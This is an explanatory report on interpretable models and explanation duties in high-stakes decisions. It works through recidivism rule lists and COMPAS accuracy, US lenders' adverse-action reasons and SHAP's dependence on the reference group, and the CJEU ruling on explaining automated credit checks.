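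Every rule list is also a decision tree. Older programs for building trees, such as CART from 1984, choose the best-looking question at each step and do not go back to reconsider. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. The newer algorithm, called CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

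λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005 for the list above, so adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 defendants in the training data. The final "otherwise" does not count as a rule, so the total penalty for this list's three rules is 0.015.

The researchers prepared about 122 conditions, each made of one or two facts. These allow 1.8 million different sequences of three conditions and 25 billion sequences of five, so trying every list soon becomes impractical. CORELS avoids most of the work:

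1. It records the best complete list found so far. Suppose that list has an R of 0.350.
2. It takes a partial list and counts the mistakes its rules already make. Later rules cannot undo them, because the first rule that fits always decides. These mistakes plus the penalty so far give a lower bound on R for every list that begins this way.
3. If the bound is no better than the record, it discards the partial list and all its extensions. For example, two rules that already misclassify 34.5% of defendants have a bound of 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, which is worse than 0.350.
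4. Otherwise it adds the best final prediction, updates the record if the result is better, and queues every extension by one more rule.
5. It stops when the queue is empty.

CORELS uses other bounds to shorten the search further. It drops any rule that classifies too few people correctly to offset the penalty for lengthening the list. When several partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the best. It also accounts for the errors that any model must make on people with identical recorded facts but different outcomes.

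When CORELS finishes, it has tried or ruled out every possible list, which proves that no list has a lower R than the one it returns. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from the prepared conditions, so a different list or another kind of model could still do better on next year's defendants.

### Points instead of rules

A similar search can produce a points table like the one for the refused loan applicant. The program allows only small whole numbers of points and again penalizes each line in the table. Rudin reproduces one such table, made by the RiskSLIM algorithm, for the risk of arrest within three years of release. One of its five lines adds a point for two or more prior arrests, and another adds a second point at a higher number. A prior arrest under a local ordinance adds a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release, and being 40 or older subtracts one.

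| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old whose only earlier arrest was under a local ordinance scores 2, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 73.1%. Without that arrest, the predicted risk would be 50%. A defence lawyer might well ask why one such arrest should count for so much.

The best point table is hard to find because the points must be whole numbers. Fitting an ordinary regression and rounding its weights is quicker, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate models. *Psychological AI* is more favourable to rounding. It describes a method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court that selects a few inputs, fits a regression and rounds the result. The method is based on the principle that less precision can improve predictions when the outcome is very uncertain.

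### Right about two-thirds of the time

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, argued that COMPAS is no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online, gave each 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, and asked who would reoffend within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports the accuracy of their pooled answers. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with and without telling people after each answer whether it was right.

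| Method, Broward County data | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66.0% | Angelino and colleagues |
| Optimal rule lists | 66.5% | Angelino and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | Dartmouth |
| Lay people, pooled answers | 67% | Dartmouth |
| Lay people, with feedback | 64% | Lin and colleagues |
| Lay people, without feedback | 62% | Lin and colleagues |
| Logistic regression on the same facts | 68% | Lin and colleagues |

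Predicting no new charge for every defendant in Angelino and colleagues' data would have been right 54% of the time. The half-point gap between the rule lists and COMPAS is much smaller than the variation between test samples. Eight other algorithms, including random forests and boosted trees, did not differ significantly from the rule lists either.

Dressel and Farid found that a simple linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* identifies the two as age and the number of previous convictions. Angelino and colleagues had already found a rule list that used the same two inputs and was about as accurate as COMPAS. In Broward County, then, the long questionnaire produced no measurable gain in accuracy, which is a strong argument against using a secret score there.

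The tie between simple and complex models is weaker evidence about complex models in general. Every method in the table is wrong about roughly a third of defendants. One researcher quoted in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) takes this to mean that "there's no signal" for a better algorithm to find. If so, we should expect simple and complex models to tie here, and the result is little evidence about problems where the data are more informative.

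Lin and colleagues did find more predictive information in another set of records, from a southwestern state. These included ten further facts about each person, on subjects such as employment and substance use. The half of the group ranked as riskiest included 80% of the people who later returned to prison when a logistic regression did the ranking, 74% when an existing risk tool did and 58% when lay people did. The lay people had received no feedback, as is usual for judges. These results support using statistics over unaided judgement, but they don't support using an opaque model, because logistic regression is readable.

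For a sentencing court, the error rate matters more than the ranking of methods, and even a completely faithful explanation would not lower it. A judge who treated medium and high COMPAS scores as predictions of a new charge would be wrong about roughly 340 of every 1,000 Broward County defendants.

### Rudin's argument, and a choice among good models

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, an objection that is especially serious in court. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the recidivism data Rudin has studied. A second model built to imitate a risk score could therefore reproduce its predictions quite well by using race, even if the score never used it. A defendant given that model as an explanation would read that race had counted against them, and a judge might believe it.

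Opaque scores are also hard to combine with what a judge knows from the case. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission at once in a short rule list. The incentives are also poor, because the company earns money from a complicated model while prisoners are harmed by its mistakes.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that deploy black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The stricter rule would probably exclude COMPAS in Broward County. Rudin accepts that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems, and that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. The milder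 rule seems easier to defend, because it would show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose without deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable.

Either rule would matter most if accurate readable models are common. They may be, because a dataset often allows many different models with almost the same error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable error. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. The Broward County results fit this idea, since rule lists, regressions and forests all reached similar accuracy. But even a large, varied set may not include a readable model, and somebody still has to search for one.

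Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individuals. Lay people's pooled answers and COMPAS were about equally accurate, yet they gave different predictions for 31% of the defendants. Optimal rule lists can disagree too. Angelino and colleagues trained on ten overlapping samples, and the list printed above is typical of seven of the results. The other three lists have an extra rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three convictions. A 24-year-old with two convictions would get a favourable prediction without that rule and an unfavourable one with it. Whoever selects the model owes that defendant a reason for the choice beyond accuracy.

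### Where readability is not enough

Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns structured data, such as ages and counts of convictions. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where it is also harder to define a readable model, but argues that some forms of interpretability can still be built in without losing accuracy. Equal accuracy between models on a table of criminal records is not evidence for that argument, and a court cannot infer anything from it about systems that interpret photographs or read witness statements.

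A readable model can also be unfair. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's 2016 report that, among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias using a different definition of fairness, and Rudin and colleagues note that the competing definitions are largely incompatible.

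The optimal rule lists do not use race, but their error rates differ between Black and white defendants in almost the same way as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because Black defendants in the data tend to be younger and have longer records, averaging 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Publishing the rules shows which inputs could produce the difference but does not remove it.

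Another objection to the printed list is that its first rule depends on sex. It predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no convictions, but a woman of the same age with no convictions gets the opposite prediction. Loomis could not establish whether COMPAS treated him in a similar way. With the rule list, a defendant could quote the rule to the judge and point out that the version using only age and convictions has comparable accuracy.

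## A refused loan in the United States: stating the principal reasons

Eric Loomis could check the facts behind his COMPAS score but could not find out which had counted most. An applicant who is refused a loan in the United States has a stronger right, because the lender must name the main factors that counted against them, though it can keep its formula secret.

In 1976, Congress added the duty to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. This is fairly easy with a points table, but boosted trees have no points, so a lender that uses them needs a separate method to work out the reasons. Such a method can give different principal reasons for the same refusal, depending on a comparison that the applicant never sees.

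### What the lender has to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose official text is on GovInfo, bans discrimination in lending and entitles every applicant who suffers "adverse action" to a statement of reasons from the lender. Adverse action covers refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the detailed rules in Regulation B.

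The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either state its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request the reasons. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach the passing score is not enough.

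The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out what this means for a scoring system:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must name a factor even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" will do, without adding that the applicant had moved in too recently.
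- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

When a decision has several stages, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan after reading the file, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used some of the same facts. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name that fact.

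Regulation B therefore requires faithfulness but very little detail. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" can check whether the credit file has the wrong opening date for an account, but won't learn how many more years of history would be enough. The notice is more useful for correcting a mistake than for planning the next application, but even correction is limited because the notice need not show the value that the lender used. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data behind a refusal made with AI.

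A reason can also be accurate but inadequate. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an earlier default hardly counted because the loan grade already reflected it. "Loan grade" would correctly name the factor that the model scored. But if the lender assigned the grade itself, giving it as the reason comes close to telling applicants that they failed the lender's own scoring system, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason. The lender would probably have to say what had lowered the grade.

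### Which rules are in force

Two CFPB documents used to explain how the duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their model was too complicated to understand. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to validate them, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

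The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers how lenders use the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. If a lender's model refuses an applicant because of their profession, the lender would probably break the rules by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if it believed that the profession mattered because of future income. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

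The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. This changed the law very little, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own and mostly applied rules that are still in Regulation B and its commentary. One of those rules forbids lenders from ticking the nearest reason on a form when it is not the real one.

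The footnote on validation is the main loss, because neither section 1002.9 nor its commentary mentions post-hoc explanations. A lender must still give accurate reasons, and it probably can't be confident that they are accurate without testing the method that produced them.

A larger change came in April 2026, but it concerned discrimination. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a seemingly neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it affected a protected group much more severely and the lender had no adequate business justification. The new rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programs aimed at disadvantaged groups.

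The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that the rule left unchanged. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the outcome of either case, because the rule did not change that duty.

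The rule does affect what an applicant can do with a reason. If a notice named a factor much more common in one racial group, the applicant might have used it to start a claim based on effects alone under the old regulation, but would need to show intent under the new one, for example that the lender chose the factor as a stand-in for race. NCLC points out that claims based on effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws for other loans.

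### Reading reasons from a points table

The applicant's points alone do not show the principal reasons, because a factor on which almost everyone gets the same low score does not explain why this applicant failed when others passed. The commentary therefore suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for a reference group. The lender can use either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The principal reasons are the factors on which this applicant fell furthest below the group's average.

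The five-line table for the refused applicant at the start of this report shows how this works. Its points measure risk, so the lender looks for factors on which the applicant has more points than the group, rather than fewer. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 5 points or more. The group averages below are invented.

| Factor | This applicant | Average, barely approved | Excess | Average, all applicants | Excess |
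|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk estimate | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Recent credit inquiry | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Few satisfactory accounts | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The outside risk estimate is the first reason with either comparison group, but the second depends on the group. It is the recent inquiry when the applicant is compared with people who only just got a loan, and the small number of satisfactory accounts when the applicant is compared with everyone who applied. A lender that states only two reasons has to choose between these, but it can avoid the choice by stating all three. The commentary permits both comparisons, and any other method whose results are substantially similar to either.

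"Outside risk estimate" does not help the applicant much, because another company calculated the number. If it counts as a credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose it with up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender must still state its own reasons.

An auditor who has the points table and the group averages can redo this whole calculation by hand.

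### How SHAP gets reasons from boosted trees

The commentary's method needs a separate score for each factor. Boosted trees do not have these scores because a single tree can combine several factors. The CFPB noted in *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, that its two example methods date from 1982 and that how they apply to AI models may be uncertain. It also listed the accuracy of explanation methods for complex models as a subject to explore. The agency later added a warning that the post described the duty incompletely and that lenders may not use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions.

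SHAP fills the gap with an idea from game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the reference group and record its average score.
2. Replace the group's value for one input with the applicant's value, and record how much the average score changes.
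3. Do the same for the next input, keeping the earlier replacements, until every input has the applicant's value.
4. Repeat this for every order in which the inputs could be replaced, and average the changes for each input.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

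The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain input i, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in that average from adding input i to S, and the first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Létoffé and colleagues define v(S) as the average output among cases that share the applicant's values for S, whereas the four steps above paste those values into the reference cases. The two methods give the same result when the inputs are independent, but they can differ when inputs are correlated, as income and loan size usually are.

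Shapley contributions add up exactly to v(N) − v(∅), the applicant's score minus the reference group's average. This property is called efficiency. In any one order, the replacements lead step by step from the reference group to the applicant, so their changes sum to the whole gap, and averaging over the orders preserves that sum. This is convenient for a lender because it leaves no part of the gap unexplained. But many other ways of dividing the gap have the same total, so a correct total is no evidence that each input got the right share.

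The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. The 17 inputs in Pratama and Tseng's system can form 131,072 sets and be ordered in about 356 trillion ways. Boosted trees allow a shortcut because their score, before conversion to a probability, is a sum over many small trees. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so a program can compute the values for each tree separately and add them. For most other models, SHAP has to estimate the values.

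To write the notice, the lender keeps the inputs that raised the risk, combines any that describe the same thing, and states the few that raised it most. A model with five inputs about late payments might give each a small share of the increase, and late payments would be missing from the notice unless the lender added the five shares together.

### One refusal, two principal reasons

Suppose a model calculates risk points as

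2a + 3b + 4ab

where a is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history and b is 1 if the applicant uses most of their card limit. Both are 0 otherwise, and the lender refuses anyone with 5 points or more. This applicant has a short history and high card use, so the total is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

Take a reference applicant who has neither problem and scores 0. There are only two orders to consider.

| Order of replacement | Short history adds | High card use adds |
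|---|---|---|
| History, then card use | 2 | 7 |
| Card use, then history | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

The extra 4 points appear only when both problems are present, so whichever input is added second gets all of them. Averaging over both orders splits them equally, which gives high card use 5 points and short history 4. The principal reason is therefore high card use.

Another reference applicant has a long history and high card use, scores 3 and gets the loan. Replacing the refused applicant's card use with this applicant's changes nothing, because both have high use. Replacing the history adds 6 points, whichever is replaced first. With this reference, the principal reason is short history, and high card use contributes 0.

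The model, the applicant and the software are the same in both cases, and both sets of contributions have the correct sum: 4 + 5 = 9 − 0, and 6 + 0 = 9 − 3. The sets differ because the first explains the gap between this applicant and somebody with a clean file, and the second explains the gap between this applicant and a heavy card user with a long history.

A real reference group is a mixture. If everyone in the group has a long history and a share p has high card use, short history gets 4 + 2p points and high card use gets 5 − 5p. These are equal when p is one-seventh, so short history becomes the principal reason once more than about 14% of the group has high card use. A lender that refreshed its reference sample could therefore change the reasons on its notices without changing the model or any decision.

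Removing the 4ab term, in which the two inputs interact, removes the dependence on order but not the dependence on the reference. The formula becomes 2a + 3b, and the applicant scores 5, which is still a refusal. Short history adds 2 points and high card use adds 3, in either order. Compared with somebody who has neither problem, the applicant's principal reason is high card use, with 3 points against 2 for short history. Compared with the heavy card user, it is short history, with 2 points against 0 for high card use.

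Readable models therefore need a reference group too. For a model that only adds up separate contributions, SHAP gives each factor the applicant's points minus the group's average points, which is the calculation the commentary describes. The pneumonia model's built-in reference group was its training patients, since each of its terms averaged zero over them. A lender has to justify its choice of group, and if its model includes interactions, it must also accept an equal split of joint effects. The only argument for an equal split is that it treats the inputs alike.

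In the version with the 4ab term, changing either factor would reverse the refusal. The applicant would score 2 without the high card use and 3 with a longer history. Yet a notice based on the heavy card user would not mention card use. It would omit the more useful reason, because the applicant could pay down a card in a few months but would need years to build a longer history. The lender could catch this omission by changing each factor in turn and rerunning the model. Regulation B forbids the lender to leave out a principal reason, though it does not require that check.

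### An input that decides the output but scores zero

Létoffé and colleagues think the problem is what SHAP measures. They illustrate this with a model small enough that anyone can see which input matters.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Input 1 is enough to determine this output, because changing input 2 makes no difference while input 1 stays at 1. Yet SHAP gives input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 0.25.

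Input 1 scores 0 because its score is the average of two changes that cancel. The average of the four outputs is 0.75, and fixing input 1 first raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. If input 2 is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing input 1 lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. In another of the paper's examples, a tree with three inputs, the deciding input again scores 0, while an input with no bearing on the case scores −0.5, the largest of the three in absolute value.

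Létoffé and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps Shapley's formula but replaces v, the average output, with a function based on a logical definition of an explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that could change the output if their values changed. Neither set may include an unnecessary input. In the small model, input 1 alone is both kinds of explanation.

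To apply a simple version of the idea to the loan example, let v(S) be 1 if the applicant's values for the inputs in S guarantee a refusal, and 0 otherwise. A short history alone does not guarantee a refusal, because with low card use the applicant would score 2. High card use alone does not either, because with a long history the applicant would score 3. Together they guarantee the refusal, so each input gets an attribution of one half. The calculation requires no reference group, and the equal attributions reflect the fact that changing either factor would be enough to avoid the refusal.

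This version also has drawbacks. It ignores the difference between 2 points and 3, and it gives weight to every possible combination of inputs, including those that no applicant has. It also requires proving what the model would do for every combination, which is easy for one small tree but likely to be very hard for the 1,650 trees in Pratama and Tseng's system.

The small models prove that SHAP can miss the deciding input, but they were built for that purpose and can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a credit model. A lender needs to know which factors produced the refusal. A score of zero for the deciding input doesn't help with that, even if it is correct as a measure of average change.

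### Tests with known answers

Whether attributions are accurate enough for a refusal notice is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to test because nobody knows the right attribution for a real applicant. Katakam (2026) points out in *AGOP-IxG* that researchers often check whether methods agree with each other instead, which rewards agreement even when the methods are wrong. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that a lender's choice of method can change the stated reasons. For example, SHAP and LIME ranked different inputs as most important for Pratama and Tseng's applicant.

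LIME makes up many slight variations of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the attributions. They describe the model well only if it is close to a straight line near the applicant.

Katakam, of the personal finance company Credit Karma, created artificial datasets in which the right answers are known. Each has 5,000 cases and 20 inputs, of which only five or six affect the outcome. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five attribution methods, including a new one called AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG multiplies each input's distance from its average by the model's slope at that point, after filtering out directions in which the model's output rarely varies.

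| How the inputs affect the outcome | Method | Relevant inputs among those ranked highest | Attribution given to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects | SHAP | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| | LIME | 91.5% | 17.2% |
| | AGOP-IxG | 89.5% | 6.6% |
| Curved effects and one product | SHAP | 51.5% | 40.9% |
| | LIME | 42.3% | 61.9% |
| | AGOP-IxG | 51.4% | 24.4% |
| Mostly products of two inputs | SHAP | 47.8% | 49.6% |
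| | LIME | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| | AGOP-IxG | 52.1% | 40.2% |

When inputs had straight-line effects on the outcome, SHAP's top five included four of the five relevant inputs on average. When the outcome depended mostly on products of inputs, its top six included slightly fewer than three of the six relevant ones. Picking inputs at random would find 25% to 30% of them. LIME found more of the relevant inputs than any other method on the straight-line data, but fewer than any other on the other two datasets. If a credit model gave similar results, about half the reasons on some notices would be factors with no real connection to repayment.

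That reading would be too pessimistic. Katakam derived the right answers from the formulas that generated the data, not from the networks. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random noise, so they may have used some of the irrelevant inputs. An attribution that names such an input would then be faithful to the network, and a refusal notice has to describe the lender's model, whatever its flaws. For the two harder datasets, Katakam also calculated the right answers by multiplying each input by a slope, which is closer to the new method than to SHAP. None of the models were boosted trees, for which SHAP can calculate its values without sampling the orders.

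The benchmark does support the conclusion that all five methods do worse when inputs interact. The worked example also became ambiguous when inputs interacted. Lenders usually choose boosted trees because these models can capture interactions.

Katakam also used real records of 30,000 credit card customers, with 23 inputs and no known right answers about which inputs mattered. This test replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with their average values, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. A better ranking should cause a larger fall. The five methods did about equally well, but the test could hardly have separated them. The network was 77.4% accurate before any inputs were replaced, and its average accuracy as up to half of them were replaced was still between about 75% and 77% for every method. The test also measures how well each method ranks inputs over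 all customers, whereas a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons for one decision.

Attributions can be wrong by mistake, and whoever supplies the model can also manipulate them. A supervisor therefore needs to be able to run the model and see the reference group, as well as the lender's list of reasons.

### What exact reasons might cost

A lender could avoid most of these problems by using a points table or an additive model without interactions. The reasons for a refusal would then follow from the model's arithmetic, and the lender would only have to pick one of the commentary's two reference groups and use it consistently. This seems the safer way to meet the duty in Regulation B, provided the readable model predicts about as well as a more complex one.

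If a readable model predicts much worse, applicants bear some of the harm. Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression might have wrongly refused hundreds more people who would have repaid, even if it explained each refusal accurately. A better readable model might avoid many of those refusals, so a lender should test one on its own past loans before deciding that it needs SHAP.

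## A refused phone contract in Austria: explaining a decision so that it can be contested

A US lender must name the main factors behind a refusal, but Regulation B does not require that the applicant be able to use them to show that the refusal was wrong. In the European Union, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people do this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people contest certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), heard a case that began with a refused phone contract for €10 a month, and ruled on what a company must explain so that people can contest such a decision.

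### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had supplied the check. The customer, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

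According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". She could not tell which facts had counted against her. The score also indicated that her credit standing was very good, although the check behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Disputing the score would therefore not have challenged the assessment that led to the refusal.

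Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The company disclosed nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK took the matter to a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
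- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the disclosure. With all of this information, CK could have recalculated her own score and tested the formula against other people's scores. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

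### What the company has to explain

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful, so a general description of how credit scoring works would not be enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. If the check behind the refusal differed from the score she received, the company must explain the difference. These duties apply even if the calculation is complex.

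Sending CK the formula would not be enough either, because the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The expert's list would therefore fail on its own, although the judgment does not prohibit a company from disclosing a formula as well. A five-line points table would probably do better, because it is short enough to serve as most of the explanation.

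The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), presents this as part of what every explanation must contain, but the CJEU left the matter to the national court.

These duties apply to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The GDPR generally bans such decisions when they have serious effects, but allows them if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has consented. The person can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot fully use these rights unless they understand why the decision was made.

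Companies might try to escape the rules by splitting the work, with an agency only calculating a score and its client only making the decision. The client would then owe an explanation of a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU had already dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case about Germany's SCHUFA credit agency. The German consumer federation vzbv explains in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that a score now counts as an automated decision itself if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the same reasoning applied to CK's credit check. The duty to explain therefore fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which knew how the calculation worked.

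Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Wisconsin judges who upheld Eric Loomis's sentence never learned how COMPAS weighed his record. Under the CJEU's ruling, an Austrian judge could learn how CK's data were weighed, although CK might still never see the formula.

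The ruling left CK's own claim for the national court to decide, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). More than five years after she first won, CK still needed the Vienna court to determine what the company had to tell her.

Borrowers have further rights under Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. When a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view and request a review by a person. These rights apply even if the processing is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve each score. The directive covers credit agreements, so it would probably not help someone refused an ordinary phone contract.

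### The nearest approval

Telling CK what change in her data would have altered the result gives her a counterfactual explanation. Strictly, a counterfactual is the nearest input that would have produced the opposite decision. A program searches for the approved case that differs least from the refused applicant, then reports the differences.

Unlike SHAP, this method needs no reference group, but someone has to decide what "nearest" means. For the refused applicant in the US loan example, either low card use or a long credit history would have been enough for approval. If distance is the number of changed entries, both alternatives are equally near, so the explanation is not unique. If distance is the time a change would take, low card use is nearer.

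The choice affects what the applicant can do. Someone who wants a loan next year would rather hear about card use. But suppose the credit file gives the wrong opening date for the applicant's oldest account, and the history is actually long. The correct score would be 3 instead of 9, and the lender should have approved the loan. An explanation that mentioned only card use would lead the applicant to pay down a debt, when correcting the date would have reversed the decision.

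In this example, the lender could report both alternatives. But with dozens of inputs, there may be too many alternatives to list, and whoever writes the program decides which ones the applicant sees.

### How much one explanation reveals

An applicant who receives a counterfactual will usually apply it to other situations. If the lender says that using 40% of a card limit would have been low enough, the applicant will assume that 35% would be too. Whether that assumption is safe depends on the kind of model the lender uses.

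*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) studies what a recipient can conclude with certainty from an explanation. It starts with every model that the lender might be using, given what the recipient knows. The prediction rules out every model that would have given this applicant a different score. An explanation is informative if it also rules out some pattern of predictions for other people. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of predictions that was possible before it.

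Suppose an applicant uses 90% of their card limit, and a search program finds that the model would approve them at 40%. If the model's decisions can vary with card use in any way, it might approve at 40% but refuse at 39% and 41%. The explanation would be correct, but the applicant couldn't infer from it how the model would decide any other case.

There are two ways to make it informative. One is to guarantee that 40% is the nearest approval. The applicant then knows that the model refuses everything closer to their current position, such as 60%. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs use search shortcuts that do not guarantee this.

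The other way is to limit how fast the score can change and to report the score at the counterfactual. Suppose the lender refuses applicants who score 5 risk points or more, the score at 40% card use is 4, and it never changes by more than 0.2 points per percentage point of card use. Card use would have to change by at least five percentage points for the score to reach 5, so the applicant can count on approval anywhere between 35% and 45% if nothing else changes.

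Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. In the table below, a gradient is the model's slope at the applicant's own data, and LIME roughly estimates this slope. An anchor is a rule such as "income below €20,000", reported with the share of cases matching the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model can be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
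| Gradient | any smooth function, even with a limited slope | a smooth function whose slope is limited and also changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-input trees of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds in some but not all matching cases | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by search | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope if the lender also reports the score |
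| Strictly nearest counterfactual | none of these | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

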